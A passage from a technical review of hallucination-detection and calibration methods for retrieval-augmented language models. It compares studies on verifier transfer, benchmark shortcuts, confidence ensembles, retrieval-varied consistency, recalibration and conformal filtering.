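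In a second paper, *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) show that a verifier can fail in this way even when the task stays the same. They trained the same type of DeBERTa verifier on SciFact and varied only how they made the insufficient evidence. When the insufficient examples used unrelated passages, the verifier recognised 22% of 54 human-checked cases in which the evidence was related but incomplete, and labelled 57% of them supported. Training on five kinds of insufficient evidence raised recognition to 92%. SURE-RAG's training data were also diverse, so the experiment makes poor transfer a plausible cause of the HaluBench result but doesn't prove it.

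HaluBench also has shortcuts. *FlashAttention with Statistics* reports that answer length alone has an AUROC of 0.970 on the HaluEval part, because correct answers are mostly short names and wrong ones are long sentences. Nomic's *Evaluating LLM Hallucination Benchmarks with Embeddings*, written with HaluBench's makers, also found that the label can largely be predicted from the answer text in that part, but not in the parts HaluBench's makers built. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), a DeBERTa model trained on HaluEval questions scored an F1 of 0.97 with the source text and 0.96 without it.

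GPT-4o had no training on these labels, so it is unlikely to have learned that long answers are usually wrong. But that pattern may have hurt SURE-RAG, because its training answers were short and HaluEval's long wrong answers repeat words from the source, which could make them look supported.

Poor transfer is therefore the better explanation. The data differ in answer length, evidence format and kind of error, but both tests involve judging whether a text supports an answer. Qiu and colleagues did not adjust any threshold for HaluBench, so we can't tell from the F1 scores how much of the failure comes from a badly placed threshold. Measuring AUROC on HaluEval answers matched for length would show whether SURE-RAG can still rank supported answers above unsupported ones.

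## Whether gains come from grounding or from adding more signals

A composite score may beat its best component for reasons other than the retrieved text. Combining several signals of any kind can average out their errors, and a better combining method can find patterns that a simple one misses. For example, much of SURE-RAG's lead over averaging came from training a classifier. Measuring what grounding adds therefore requires knowing how much a system gains from a better combining method and how much it gains from extra signals that don't use sources.

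### A detector that reads answers word by word

Itkin (2026), in *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, trained a detector to find unsupported words in an answer. The study uses RAGTruth's 15,090 training answers and 2,700 test answers, which come from six older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. A word counts as hallucinated if more than half of its characters fall in a span that annotators marked, which is true of 5.6% of the words.

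Each word gets 33 features. Twenty are text features, such as the word's length, its position and whether it appears in the source. Seven come from an NLI model that compares the word's sentence with the source. The other six mainly measure surprisal, which is high when a language model gives a word a low probability.

The surprisal comes from TinyLlama, a separate model with 1.1 billion parameters, so it does not measure the answering model's confidence. It is also a weak signal, with an AUROC of about 0.55, and it partly reflects writing style. TinyLlama was less certain about hallucinated words than correct ones, but the difference shrank from 0.295 to 0.090 when Itkin compared answers from the same model instead of different models.

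A small recurrent network reads the features of the whole answer in both directions and scores every word. Its AUROC averaged 0.840 over ten training runs, compared with 0.730 for a logistic regression that scores each word separately. Itkin writes that no single signal exceeds 0.641, but this is the figure for the best single feature, an NLI measure. A whole family of features does much better, as these results from single training runs show:

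| Combiner | Text features only | All 33 features | Gain from NLI and surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.702 | 0.730 | 0.028 |
| Convolutional network (reads nearby words) | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.019 |
| Recurrent network (reads the whole answer) | 0.832 | 0.845 | 0.013 |

Replacing logistic regression with the recurrent network adds 0.130 when both use only the text features. Giving the recurrent network NLI and surprisal as well adds a tenth as much.

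Itkin's ablations show that an entailment model adds little to word overlap on these data, but they don't show how well the detector would do without grounding. All four feature sets compared include the overlap features, which are crude measures of grounding themselves. These make up eleven of the twenty text features and track which words also appear in the source. Together with the NLI features, 18 of the 33 features depend on the source.

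### How much the sequence model contributes

Itkin divides the increase from 0.641 to 0.840 into two parts. Combining all 33 features in a logistic regression adds 0.089, and replacing the regression with the recurrent network adds another 0.110. Most of the gain from combining features comes from within the text family, since logistic regression on text features alone reaches 0.702.

To find out why the recurrent network does better, Itkin added its abilities one at a time:

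| Model | AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.730 | – |
| Larger neural network, each word separately | 0.765 | 0.035 |
| Recurrent network, words in random order | 0.791 | 0.026 |
| Recurrent network, words in their real order | 0.840 | 0.049 |

Word order matters because hallucinated words come in runs. A word is hallucinated 90.2% of the time when the previous word is, but only 0.6% of the time when the previous word is correct. If the detector finds clear evidence that one word is hallucinated, it can raise the scores of the words around it.

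Some of this gain comes from how annotators mark errors. If an annotator marks the phrase "in the spring of 1987" because the date is invented, "in", "the" and "of" all count as hallucinated. A sequence model can learn to mark these words too, but that helps a reviewer little once the year is flagged. A score for a whole answer would probably benefit less from word order. When Itkin computed AUROC by answer instead of pooling all the words, it fell to 0.795.

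The sequence model's advantage doesn't depend on these particular features. Itkin also tried Lookback Lens, an earlier method that measures how much of a model's attention goes to the source rather than to the answer so far. With Qwen3-14B reading the open models' answers, the Lookback Lens features had an AUROC of 0.726 in a logistic regression and 0.838 in the recurrent network. That gain of 0.112 is close to the gain with Itkin's own features.

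Much of the recurrent network's advantage over logistic regression disappears on new data. Itkin trained both models on RAGTruth and tested them on PsiloQA, a question-answering set in which 53% of the words are hallucinated. The network scored 0.634 and logistic regression 0.618. When the models were trained on PsiloQA and tested on RAGTruth, the network led by 0.052.

Adding inputs can improve or worsen detection. Adding the attention features to Itkin's 33 features raised AUROC from 0.819 to 0.866. Adding the answering model's internal activations lowered it from 0.833 to 0.793 on Mistral 7B's answers and from 0.770 to 0.748 on Llama 2 7B's. Itkin attributes the drop to noise. Each word had 16,384 activation values, so a small network could easily have learned accidental patterns from them.

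### Ensembles without retrieved text

Bouchard and Chauhan combined confidence signals without any retrieved sources. Their ensemble is a weighted average,

$$s = \sum_k w_k s_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1$$

where each $s_k$ is a score between 0 and 1. The scores cover agreement among 15 samples, token probabilities and the verdicts of language model judges. A search program called Optuna tries different weights and keeps those with the highest AUROC on answers that have already been graded. Bouchard and Chauhan tuned the weights on four fifths of the answers, tested them on the rest, and repeated this until every fifth had served as the test set. For a second test, they tuned the weights and a threshold together to get the highest F1.

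The experiments used four models from 2024 or earlier (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. The ensemble beat all its components on AUROC in 18 of the 24 model-dataset pairs, and on F1 in 16. The published tables give the best score for each pair but not the second best, so they don't show how large the lead was.

*When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, tested ensembles on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single signal in 30 of 32 settings, which included code and long answers. In the 20 settings with short answers, the difference in AUROC averaged 0.031 and ranged from −0.007 to 0.066. On the two sets of factual questions, HotpotQA and SimpleQA,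 it averaged 0.021.

These gains are about as large as those of some composites that use sources. Z-FMN, for instance, beat its best single signal by 0.026 on links. The comparison is rough because the data and units differ. Still, a lead of two or three hundredths is clearly possible without grounding. To show that the sources helped, a grounded composite needs a larger lead or a comparison with an equally well-tuned ensemble of confidence signals.

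Chauhan and colleagues chose the best single signal after seeing the test results, which makes that signal a demanding baseline. But they also report the best of four combiners in each setting, which favours the ensemble. Very small differences are unreliable here too. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on HotpotQA, the best signal that needs no token probabilities has an AUROC of 0.828, while the best signal of any kind has 0.818. The second figure could not be lower than the first if both came from the same answers and splits.

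The choice of combiner mattered most on OpenR1-Math, a set of mathematics problems. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.90 there for both Gemini models, while the weighted average levelled off between 0.80 and 0.86. The weighted average was competitive on HotpotQA and SimpleQA. Gradient-boosted trees sometimes got worse with more training data. Chauhan and colleagues recommend logistic regression as the best compromise, and it often needed only 100 to 200 labelled answers.

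Adding more signals of the same kind helped much less. Ensembles of six token-probability measures beat the best of the six in only 11 of 20 settings. Ensembles of signals that don't use token probabilities beat their best member in 19 of 20 settings, perhaps because exact matching, entailment and embedding similarity capture different kinds of disagreement.

An ensemble without sources may still use information that the answering model lacks. In the 2025 tests, GPT-4o was usually the best judge, including of answers written by weaker models. It could reject an answer based on a fact that the answering model had not learned. Part of the ensemble's gain may therefore come from what a second model has learned, which serves some of the same purpose as a retrieved passage.

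### Errors that more confidence signals cannot catch

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers by whether the model repeats them across samples and whether it gives them high token probabilities. Agreement between samples can catch answers that vary, and token probabilities can catch answers with low probability. Neither can catch wrong answers that the model repeats with high probability, so detecting those requires a judge model, preferably one from another developer.

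Judges also failed on a set of 500 questions that have no answer. The best of 15 scorers had an AUROC of 0.587 for Llama 3 8B and 0.528 for both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, where chance is 0.5, so combining such signals is unlikely to help much. Passages might help in these cases, because a search that finds nothing relevant is new evidence for both the model and the judge.

Confidence signals also became less useful for stronger models. On trivia questions, Chauhan found that the best scorer reached 0.844 for Llama 3 8B but only 0.675 for GPT-4o and 0.670 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Grounding may therefore add more for stronger models, if it catches the errors they still make.

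### Agreement across different searches

Another way to use retrieval is to change the passages and check whether the answer stays the same. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) does this for systems that search several times while reasoning. A poor passage from an early search can affect the next query and lead to further reasoning errors, and ordinary resampling may repeat the mistake.

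Their method, Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning Consistency (R2C), first lets the system answer normally. It then creates ten alternative answers. For each one, it chooses one of three actions at random:

- It rewrites a search query in different words, which may bring back other passages.
- It tells the model to treat the earlier results as unhelpful and search again.
- It summarises the passages and has the model check whether the final answer is supported and correct. If the check fails, the model starts a new line of reasoning.

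The first two actions apply at a randomly chosen step, and the third always applies at the end. The system then continues as usual until it has an answer. As with ordinary sample agreement, the score is the share of alternative answers that match the original. The score reflects uncertainty about retrieval because a different query can lead to a different answer, so it needs no separate grounding term.

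Soudani and colleagues tested R2C with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in five systems, on 500 questions from each of three datasets. Three of the comparison methods also draw ten alternatives and score them by the same vote, so the four differ only in how they produce the alternatives.

| How the alternatives differ from the original | Distinct passages per score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same passages, new final reasoning | 5.8 | 0.706 |
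| Fresh start from the question | 15.4 | 0.743 |
| Restart from a random step | 16.4 | 0.765 |
| R2C's three actions | 24.7 | 0.820 |

The more passages a method retrieved, the better its score ranked answers. The number of alternatives and the voting rule stayed the same, so this is good evidence that varying the retrieval helps. It doesn't fully isolate retrieval, since R2C also prompts the model to doubt its earlier results and check its answer. When the researchers tried each action alone, the best one depended on the system. For one older system, the answer check alone beat the full mix of actions.

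R2C had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 15 pairings of system and dataset. In the other pairing, the method that kept the same passages did best, scoring 0.813 compared with 0.758 for R2C. P(True), a single self-rating, came closest to R2C on average, at 0.767. When three of the systems ran on other models, R2C beat restarting from a random step by 0.037 on Gemma 2 9B and 0.093 on GPT-4o mini.

R2C was also better at deciding when to answer. It made the right decision 80.3% of the time, compared with 75.4% for restarting from a random step. But the five systems answered only about 28% of the questions correctly on average, so refusing every question would have been right about 72% of the time.

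All this sampling takes a lot of computation. With three alternatives instead of ten, R2C reached an AUROC of about 0.77 and generated about 700 tokens, while the other voting methods needed ten alternatives and about 1,700 tokens to do as well. On that basis, Soudani and colleagues call R2C 2.5 times more efficient. But the count leaves out the extra searches and the passages the model has to read. Running the alternatives in parallel reduces the wait but not the total computation.

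R2C can catch some errors that ordinary agreement misses. If one misleading passage caused the answer, a different search may avoid it, and the alternative answers will then disagree with the original. But if many pages repeat the same falsehood, new searches will probably find it again, and R2C will give the wrong answer a high score.

### A fair test of what grounding adds

To separate the effect of grounding from the rest, researchers would have to keep the answers, the labels and the combiner the same, and change only the inputs. They would also need a version with extra confidence signals in place of the grounding signals, because any informative input might help. The figures in this example are invented:

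| Inputs to the same combiner | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Three confidence signals | 0.78 |
| Six confidence signals | 0.80 |
| Three confidence and three grounding signals | 0.83 |

Comparing the last row with the first would suggest that grounding adds 0.05, but it adds only 0.03 over six confidence signals. The extra confidence signals should measure something different from the first three, because near-copies would make grounding look better than it is.

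How the signals are combined also matters. A plain weighted sum ignores interactions between signals, so it may understate how much grounding helps. A more flexible method may overfit, as XGBoost probably did on FRANQ's short answers. Running the comparison with both logistic regression and a random forest would show whether the result depends on the method.

Researchers should test each version of the score against truth and faithfulness separately, because an entailment score will almost certainly help predict faithfulness but may not help find false answers. The test should include some questions with missing passages and some with false passages.

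Tests also need to control for answer length. In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) matched faithful and hallucinated answers by word count, which reduced classifiers that used only length to near chance. Perplexity still had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91 at detecting unsupported details edited into answers. Its performance sometimes weakened when the model received only the top passage and recovered with a second one, so a test at a single retrieval depth could be misleading.

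The test would also need to be fairly large. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.014. When two scores are computed on the same answers, their AUROC estimates tend to be correlated. If the correlation is 0.8, the difference between them has a 95% margin of about 0.017, so a gain of 0.02 would only just be detectable. Tests with 200 questions can't reliably detect differences of that size.

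Some existing comparisons come close to testing whether gains come from grounding or from adding another signal. Joren and colleagues compared confidence with and without a sufficient-context label on the same answers, but did not try replacing the label with an extra confidence signal. Kaman tested Z-FMN with and without its source opinion, but only against faithfulness labels. The answers that Chauhan and colleagues collected for DROP would be convenient for a first test. Each DROP question comes with a paragraph to read, so an entailment score could be added for each paragraph without collecting new answers or labels. The ensemble's lead was also largest on DROP, at 0.051 on average.

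## Whether the scores match observed error rates

*AB-RAG* (Kamthan, 2026) clips the weighted sum to between 0 and 1 "so it can be read as a confidence", but limiting the range does not ensure that the score is a probability. Squaring every score would also keep it between 0 and 1 and leave the ranking unchanged, yet a score of 0.8 would become 0.64. At most one of those numbers can match the share of such answers that are right. The formula gives no reason to prefer either, so labelled answers are needed to check whether one of them does.

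### Testing a score on held-out answers

The test groups answers by score and compares each group's average score with its share of correct answers, as expected calibration error (ECE) does. It also calculates an uncertainty interval for each share. The test requires labelled answers that were not used to choose the weights or thresholds.

On TriviaQA, 80 of Claude Haiku's 139 answers above AB-RAG's threshold were right, which gives a 95% interval for accuracy of about 49% to 66%. All 139 scored at least 0.70, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between that minimum score and their accuracy. None of the 61 answers below the threshold matched the reference, which is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 5%. For the 19 low-scoring HotpotQA answers, the limit is about 15%.

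Intervals matter most for high scores, because a good score leaves few errors there to count. In each of these invented groups, 4% of the answers are wrong:

| Answers in the group | Wrong answers | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 1.1% to 13.5% |
| 200 | 8 | 2.0% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 3.0% to 5.4% |

With 50 high-scoring answers, the test can't distinguish 98% accuracy from 88%. If a fifth of all answers score this high, getting a group of 1,000 requires labelling about 5,000 answers. The intervals also don't account for labelling mistakes. If annotators wrongly reject 2% of the right answers, a true error rate of 2% looks like about 4%.

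Measured calibration also depends on which answers are included. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) computes ECE only on the code snippets that its detector flagged. This excludes the errors that the detector missed, so the paper also computes a Brier score over all snippets.

A score that is well calibrated on average can still be too high for some kinds of question and too low for others. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of questions about state capitals and requests for academic citations. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on the capitals and 55% on the citations, and every answer scores 0.75. With equal numbers of each, the score is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is 20 points too low for the capitals and 20 points too high for the citations.

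Multicalibration requires the score to match observed frequencies within groups of prompts as well as overall. The groups come from clustering similar prompts or from having the model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. The basic algorithm repeatedly finds the combination of group and score level that contributes most to the calibration error, then shifts those scores to the observed frequency. It can overfit when a combination contains few examples. For a composite score, an obvious way to form groups is by whether the source supports the claim. FRANQ follows the same idea with separate fits for supported and unsupported claims.

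### Correcting for the wrong base rate

A score can also be too high because its formula starts from the wrong error rate. Let $r$ be the raw risk that a claim is wrong, $\pi$ the assumed share of wrong claims, and $\pi'$ the true share. Bayes' rule gives the corrected risk $r'$:

$$\frac{r'}{1-r'} = \frac{r}{1-r} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose the formula assumes that half of all claims are wrong, but the true share is 7.4%, as it was for the links in Kaman's test of Z-FMN. A raw risk of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1. A share of 7.4% corresponds to odds of 0.074/0.926, or about 0.08, and the assumed share of 50% corresponds to odds of 1. The corrected odds are 4 × 0.08 = 0.32, which gives a risk of 0.32/1.32, or about 0.24.

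This correction is valid only if the raw score is a true posterior probability under the assumed error rate. For example, evidence that produces a score of 0.8 must be exactly four times as likely for a wrong claim as for a right one. The distribution of evidence among wrong claims, and among right ones, must also be the same at both error rates.

Z-FMN's risk does not clearly meet this condition. It is calculated from counts of how often the resamples and entailment verdicts support a link, and those counts are not likelihood ratios. The base rate also has far less influence in Z-FMN's formula than it would under Bayes' rule. One way to test the correction is to look at the riskiest 5% of links, of which 36.5% were hallucinated. The correction would fit if their raw risks were around 0.88.

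The correction has a better basis for Itkin's word-level detector. Only 5.6% of the words in the data are hallucinated, so the training loss gives each of them about 17 times the weight of a correct word. A network that minimised this loss perfectly would overstate the odds of hallucination by the same factor. Dividing these odds by 17 would turn a raw score of 0.8 into 0.19. But a real network may not minimise the loss perfectly, and Itkin's main results cover ranking and classification, not calibration.

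Fitting the scores to labelled answers is safer because it doesn't require a theory of what the raw score means. It also takes little extra work, since anyone who knows the true error rate has probably already labelled a sample of answers to measure it.

### Logistic and isotonic recalibration

Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, passes the raw score $s$ through an S-shaped curve:

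$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bs)}}$$

The curve has only two parameters to learn, $a$ and $b$, so it needs relatively few labels. If $b$ is positive, the curve keeps every answer in the same order and creates no ties, so AUROC doesn't change. Because the curve's shape is fixed, no choice of $a$ and $b$ will fit well if a score is too high in the middle of its range but accurate at both ends.

When the raw score is already a probability, one can apply the same curve to its log odds. The fitted $b$ is then called the calibration slope, and a value below 1 indicates overconfidence. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found a median slope of 0.36 when OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol judged whether texts contained hallucinations. At that slope, with $a$ at zero, a stated 90% chance of hallucination would correspond to an actual chance of about 69%.

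Isotonic regression, which FRANQ uses, can fit any rising pattern but needs more labels to fit it reliably. Its output is a step function, so answers with different raw scores can receive the same calibrated score. In the earlier six-claim example, AUROC rises from 0.89 to 0.94 on the fitting data because one wrongly ordered pair becomes a tie. On new answers, ties may instead erase real differences. They also make coverage jump as the threshold changes, because all answers on a step are accepted or rejected together.

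Isotonic regression is least reliable at its highest and lowest steps. In the same example, it gives the top two claims a probability of 1 because both happened to be true, so a user would see certainty based on only two labels. With only one or two hundred labelled answers, logistic recalibration is usually safer, unless a plot of the scores shows that its curve doesn't fit.

### Out-of-fold calibration in HALT-RAG

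A classifier tends to be overconfident on its training examples, so recalibration has to use its scores on examples it was not trained on. Goswami and Kurra (2025), in *HALT-RAG*, do this without setting aside a calibration set. They split the labelled examples into five parts, train on four and score the fifth, and repeat until every example has a score from a classifier that was not trained on it. Then they fit the recalibration to these out-of-fold scores.

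HALT-RAG detects unsupported text. Two NLI models compare the answer with the source in windows of 320 tokens, and a small classifier combines their outputs with word overlap and text length. HALT-RAG doesn't measure generation confidence, so it shows how to calibrate a grounding score but not how well a combined score can be calibrated.

On HaluEval, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.011 for summaries, 0.005 for question answering and 0.013 for dialogue. Goswami and Kurra used logistic recalibration for question answering and isotonic regression for the other two tasks.

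The paper describes fitting the recalibration on the out-of-fold scores and computing all the results on those same scores, which would make the ECEs too low. Isotonic regression would have an ECE of zero on the data used to fit it, because each step equals the observed frequency of its examples. The reported values are above zero, so the procedure probably differed from this description. Either way, a separate test set would give a clearer result.

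The low errors may also depend on HaluEval itself, because HALT-RAG's inputs let it use the answer-length shortcut in the question-answering part.

Half of the examples are hallucinated, which is far above the rate in many real systems. At the chosen threshold, HALT-RAG catches 85% of the bad summaries and wrongly flags 34% of the good ones, so 71% of its flags are right. If only 7.4% of summaries were bad and those two rates stayed the same, about 17% of its flags would be right. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) makes the general point that precision depends on how common errors are, while measures based on the ROC curve do not. The detector's AUROC would therefore not reflect this drop in precision.

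### What a conformal guarantee covers

Geissler and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems and Volkswagen built a system that uses conformal prediction to filter retrieved chunks before passing them to Llama 3 8B. The filtering does not treat the retrieval scores as probabilities.

The researchers begin with questions whose source documents are known. For each question, a keyword search retrieves ten chunks. A chunk counts as correct if it comes from the source document. For Natural Questions, which has long documents, a chunk must also share enough wording with the reference answer. The researchers then choose a cut-off that about 90% of the correct chunks reach.

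Suppose the calibration data contain 99 correct chunks and the cut-off is the 90th highest of their scores. A new correct chunk from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of reaching the cut-off. This holds however the scores are distributed, provided the chunks are exchangeable, which means that the new chunk could just as well have been one of the calibration chunks.

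The guarantee therefore covers the share of correct chunks that the filter keeps, although the paper's formula describes the share of kept chunks that are correct. For instance, suppose a search returns 100 correct chunks and 900 incorrect ones. If the filter keeps 90 of the correct chunks and 300 of the incorrect ones, it meets the 90% target, but only 23% of the chunks it keeps are correct.

The guarantee also applies only to the top ten chunks that the search returns, so the filter cannot keep a correct chunk that the search missed. Geissler and colleagues measure the share of questions with at least one kept chunk, which should be close to 90%. It was 91.1% on Natural Questions, but 75.8% on FinQA and 61.4% on TAT-QA, two sets of financial questions where the search often missed the right chunk. This check is indirect because a kept chunk counts even if it is wrong. Measuring how many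 correct chunks the filter keeps on held-out questions would test the guarantee directly.

Filtering also made answers worse on those financial questions. The share that GPT-3.5 judged consistent fell from 59.7% to 49.5% on FinQA and from 65.3% to 49.7% on TAT-QA. On ExpertQA, where the search worked well, it rose from 53.0% to 59.5%. Adding a reranker also disturbed the guarantee, because it filled the top ten with high-scoring correct chunks and pushed out incorrect ones. The filter then accepted more than the chosen error rate implied.

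A second stage checks the answer with a version of Lookback Lens that measures the model's attention to each chunk separately. A logistic regression uses these measurements to predict GPT-3.5's consistency verdict. Its AUROC reached 0.77 on questions from the same group of datasets. AUROC is not a detection rate, so the paper's abstract is wrong to present this as a 77% chance of detecting inconsistent answers.

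A version that also included attention to the question and system prompt reached 0.82. Geissler and colleagues still prefer the first version because the second may learn which topics produce more errors instead of checking the retrieved text. Neither version has a conformal guarantee, and the researchers don't report whether either version's scores match observed frequencies. The system therefore doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, since the right document can contain a mistake and the model can misread a correct chunk.

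### How uncertainty varies with the domain and retrieval method

Conformal prediction can also be applied to answers if there is a fixed list of options. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *URAG*, turn eight datasets into multiple-choice questions and keep every option that passes a cut-off, so that the set contains the right option about 90% of the time. A larger set means more uncertainty. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B, without retrieval and with a basic search:

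| Dataset | Accuracy without / with search | Average set size without / with search |
|---|---|---|
| HealthVer (health claims) | 45% / 54% | 2.62 / 2.65 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 45% / 70% | 2.59 / 1.94 |
| ODEX (short coding tasks) | 88% / 86% | 1.66 / 1.69 |
| LCA (descriptions of code changes) | 21% / 76% | 4.64 / 2.46 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 34% / 40% | 3.48 / 3.54 |
| CRAG (general questions) | 55% / 68% | 2.61 / 2.29 |

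Retrieval made the model more accurate and less uncertain on SciFact, LCA and CRAG. On HealthVer, accuracy rose by nine points, but the sets still contained an average of 2.65 of the three options, so the guarantee ruled out very little.

The retrieval method also matters. REPLUG, which runs the model on each document separately and combines the probabilities, was almost as accurate on average as basic search. But its sets averaged 3.37 options, compared with 2.42 for basic search, apparently because combining the separate predictions spread the probability over more options. A cut-off fitted for one method would therefore suit the other poorly, even with the same model and questions.

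Adding ten irrelevant documents to the ten retrieved ones made most methods less accurate and less certain on LCA and on DialFact, a set of claims from conversations. It had little effect on ODEX, where the model already did well without retrieval.

With basic search, the sets contained the right option 86% to 93% of the time. The lowest figure, on SciFact, is within the margin expected with 187 calibration questions and 187 test questions. The calibration and test questions came from the same dataset, so the results do not show whether a cut-off transfers between domains. The guarantee also requires the right answer to be on a list of options, which open-ended questions do not have.

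### Calibration after a change of model, domain or retriever

There is little direct evidence on how well a composite stays calibrated when the data or the answering model changes. FRANQ, SURE-RAG and HALT-RAG all have low ECEs, but each was tested on the same kind of data it was fitted on. Fadeeva and colleagues also tested FRANQ with irrelevant and falsified passages, but for those tests they report ranking measures, not ECE. Itkin's detector lost less than 4% of its AUROC on answers from models that were not in its training data, but AUROC does not measure calibration.

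*SHAM-Bench* (2026) finds that fine-tuned, single-purpose detectors carry the hallucination rate of their training data over to new data. A model trained on RAGTruth summaries, which contain few hallucinations, predicted too few on other data, while one trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of the training examples contain a hallucination, predicted too many.

The most recent test, from October 2026, is by Liu and colleagues. They had GPT-6 Sol and five "decision models" judge whether each of 9,852 texts contained a particular kind of hallucination. A decision model returns a probability for each of a fixed set of verdicts, without a written explanation. A composite score could use any of these models as its grounding signal, though the models are not composite scores themselves.

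Four of the decision models were mildly overconfident, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.083 to 0.136. The fifth, GPT-6 Luna, had an ECE of 0.187, and GPT-6 Sol had 0.157. Sol gave at least 90% confidence to 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors, so a confidence threshold of 0.9 would leave most of its errors in place. The error rate among those verdicts was only about a fifth lower than Sol's overall error rate.

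Among the decision models, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model explained 15%, so a score probably needs a new calibration check when the questions change, even if the model stays the same. The most striking failure was on RAGTruth, where GPT-6 Luna's accuracy stayed below 50% at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95. RAGTruth's original labels miss many hallucinated spans, so some of Luna's apparent false alarms may have flagged real errors, but better labels would have to reverse many verdicts to remove the problem.

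This table lists what each study measured. The labels differ, so ECE values in different rows are not directly comparable.

| Score | Source | Calibration evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB-RAG | Kamthan | Accuracy above and below a threshold; no ECE | Exact match with a reference answer |
| Confidence and sufficient context | Joren and colleagues | None | Correct answer |
| FRANQ, calibrated, Llama 3B | Fadeeva and colleagues | ECE 0.07 on short answers, 0.02 to 0.03 on long ones | Truth |
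| Z-FMN | Kaman | ECE 0.349 on links | Support in the source |
| SURE-RAG | Qiu and colleagues | ECE 0.030, or 0.020 after recalibration | Support in the evidence |
| HALT-RAG | Goswami and Kurra | ECE 0.005 to 0.013 | HaluEval's hallucination labels |
| Word-level detector | Itkin | No ECE | Support in the source |
| Chunk filter and attention check | Geissler and colleagues | Share of questions with a kept chunk; none for the answer score | Right source document for chunks; GPT-3.5's verdict for answers |
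| URAG's answer sets | Nguyen and colleagues | Share of sets containing the right option | Correct option |
| HalluScan's single detectors | Cherif | ECE 0.083 to 0.510 | Automatic matching with a reference answer |
| Hallucination judges | Liu and colleagues | ECE 0.083 to 0.187; calibration slope | Hallucination labels from six datasets |
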